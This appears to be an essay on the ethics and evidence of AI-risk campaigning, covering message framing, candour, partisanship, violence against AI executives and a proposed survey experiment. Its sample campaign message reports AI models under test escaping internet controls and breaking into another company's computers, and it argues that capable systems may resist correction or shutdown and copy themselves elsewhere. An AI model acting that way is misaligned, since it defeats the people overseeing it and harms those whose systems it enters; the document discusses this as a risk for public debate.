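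### Leading with a harm one does not chiefly fear

A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about teenagers and chatbots may mislead listeners about what she wants, even if everything she says is true. If they find out later, they have reason to suspect her other claims too. García Martínez advises campaigners never to change their message to please one party, because politicians talk to each other. MIRI says that many people in more pragmatic organisations privately agree with it but weaken the message in public.

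Advocates can choose which true thing to say first without deceiving anyone, as teachers and doctors do all the time. PauseAI UK calls job losses and autonomous weapons a "stepping stone" towards thinking about extinction, but it also says they are important in themselves, and it states its goal in its name. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy openly, so anyone can read why they recommend talking about children.

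A useful check is whether the message would still work if listeners knew why the campaigner had chosen it. A sentence such as "I worry about this, and even more about what comes next" would probably be enough to tell them. Being open in this way may do little to weaken the message, since telling people in advance that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory made no detectable difference to the result.

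MIRI states its beliefs candidly, but a sincere advocate can still be badly overconfident. One commenter on its strategy put the chance of extinction below 20% and complained that MIRI made few predictions anyone could check before extinction. A candid campaigner should tell people that many experts think the danger is much smaller than she does.

### Party capture, hostility and violence

Support for safety rules crosses party lines in the United States, but that could change if one party adopted AI safety as its own cause. Relying on one party can also be risky. In Britain, the Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak, but lgonza reports that only 49 remained after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024.

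García Martínez noticed little difference between parties in her briefings. A legislator's background, such as a computing degree, mattered more. With voters, it may matter which harm a message describes. In Trippenbach's test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers regard children's safety as a concern of both parties. An environmental argument could appeal to the British public but make AI safety look like a left-wing cause to American conservatives, though nobody seems to have tested this.

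Critics also say that alarming people encourages violence. After the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others in the industry blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology.

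The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* condemns the attack but argues that the industry's own statements fed the hostility. For years, executives including Altman had told the public that AI might kill everyone or take their jobs. The article also describes a shooting in Indianapolis three days earlier. Someone fired 13 shots into the home of a councilman who had supported a data centre, and a note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers".

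Neither side has shown what caused either attack. Lehane and Sacks both have an interest in discrediting the industry's critics, but that doesn't make them wrong. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill his family may think violence is justified, so campaigners who spread that belief have a particular duty to reject violence. Campaigning on more immediate harms instead would not remove the danger, since the Indianapolis note was about a data centre. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act, so campaigners may be tempted to provoke it. They can reduce the risk of violence by directing anger at a law instead of a person, and by giving people something lawful to do.

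### Persuasion that would also work for a false claim

If a message convinces 60% of its readers whether or not the danger it describes is real, a legislator learns nothing about the danger from seeing that the public is convinced. Campaigners for the opposite view could also use the same technique to undo the result.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment on carefully matched stories. The results suggest that people see more risk in AI when they can easily picture the harm. But the article warns that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power. Advocates are safer using vivid accounts of real events, because reporters and rival companies can expose invented ones. Evidence also accounted for most of the effect of the conversations with conspiracy believers.

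### One warning, written twice

A detailed report might put the case like this:

Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a system may learn goals they did not intend. Many goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so a sufficiently capable system might resist correction. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. Critics reply that no such system exists and that engineers could switch it off. Governments should fund more research on alignment and scalable oversight.

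Advice for campaigners already covers the tone. Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting with shared values, speaking plainly and staying constructive. On social media, a stronger push may work better. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports a trial on 350,000 people, in which urgent messages that told people what to do beat polite ones, although people had said they preferred the polite kind. Using these and the earlier findings, a campaigner might write:

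> In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI, which disclosed this itself, had relaxed some safeguards for the test. Companies are building much more capable systems, and they have no reliable way to make them do only what we want. We are campaigning because we think a future system could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone, though experts disagree about how likely that is. Engineers might not be able to switch such a system off, because if it can break into other computers, it might copy itself there first. Independent inspectors should test the most powerful systems before companies release them. You can help by emailing your representative today to ask for a law that requires this.

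The evidence for the changes varies a good deal.

| Change | Finding behind it | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a real incident | Engagious's August groups found future dangers plausible after hearing one | Weak, because the firm changed other parts of the script |
| Notes that OpenAI disclosed it | Young and de‐Wit's model of bias, in which claims against a speaker's interest deserve more weight | Moderate in general, untested for AI |
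| Puts extinction after loss of control | Extinction came last in two message studies | Moderate for not opening with it, none for this exact order |
| Answers the off-switch objection | Replies to people's own reasons weakened conspiracy beliefs | Strong for conspiracy theories, untested for AI warnings |
| Leaves out the 5% estimate | The argument from expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' poll | Weak, with about 45 people per argument |
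| Proposes a remedy | Fear appeals that included one worked about twice as well across 127 papers | Strong for health, tentative for AI |
| Asks for an email today | Directive climate messages did better in the trial LSE describes | Moderate, from another subject |

Leaving out the 5% figure is the hardest change to defend. The figure would probably reassure many readers, but that is a poor reason to hide it, and a candid campaigner might include it and accept a smaller effect. The effects of the other changes may not add together, since nobody has tested them in combination.

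### What a good test would measure

Researchers could randomly assign people to read the detailed version, the rewritten one or an unrelated text. Some people in each group should also see a company's best reply before answering any questions. Researchers should measure worry and estimated likelihood separately, then ask people to rank AI against other issues and to choose between testing, a ban and no new rules. They should also count the emails people send, and ask everyone the same questions again two months later.

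Such a test needs about 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 3% of one group and 5% of another would send an email. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, budgets at most about $8 to recruit each participant. At that price, recruiting three groups would cost about $37,000, not including the follow-up survey.

For about $12,000 more, the researchers could add a fourth group and give it a warning in the same style about a danger that doesn't exist, such as phone masts that spread disease. They would have to tell these participants the truth afterwards. If the false warning worked as well as the true one, the effect would be due to the style. The researchers should also ask every group whether violence against AI companies is ever justified. And they should tell some readers of the rewritten version that the campaigner's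 main fear is extinction, to see whether those readers trust her less.
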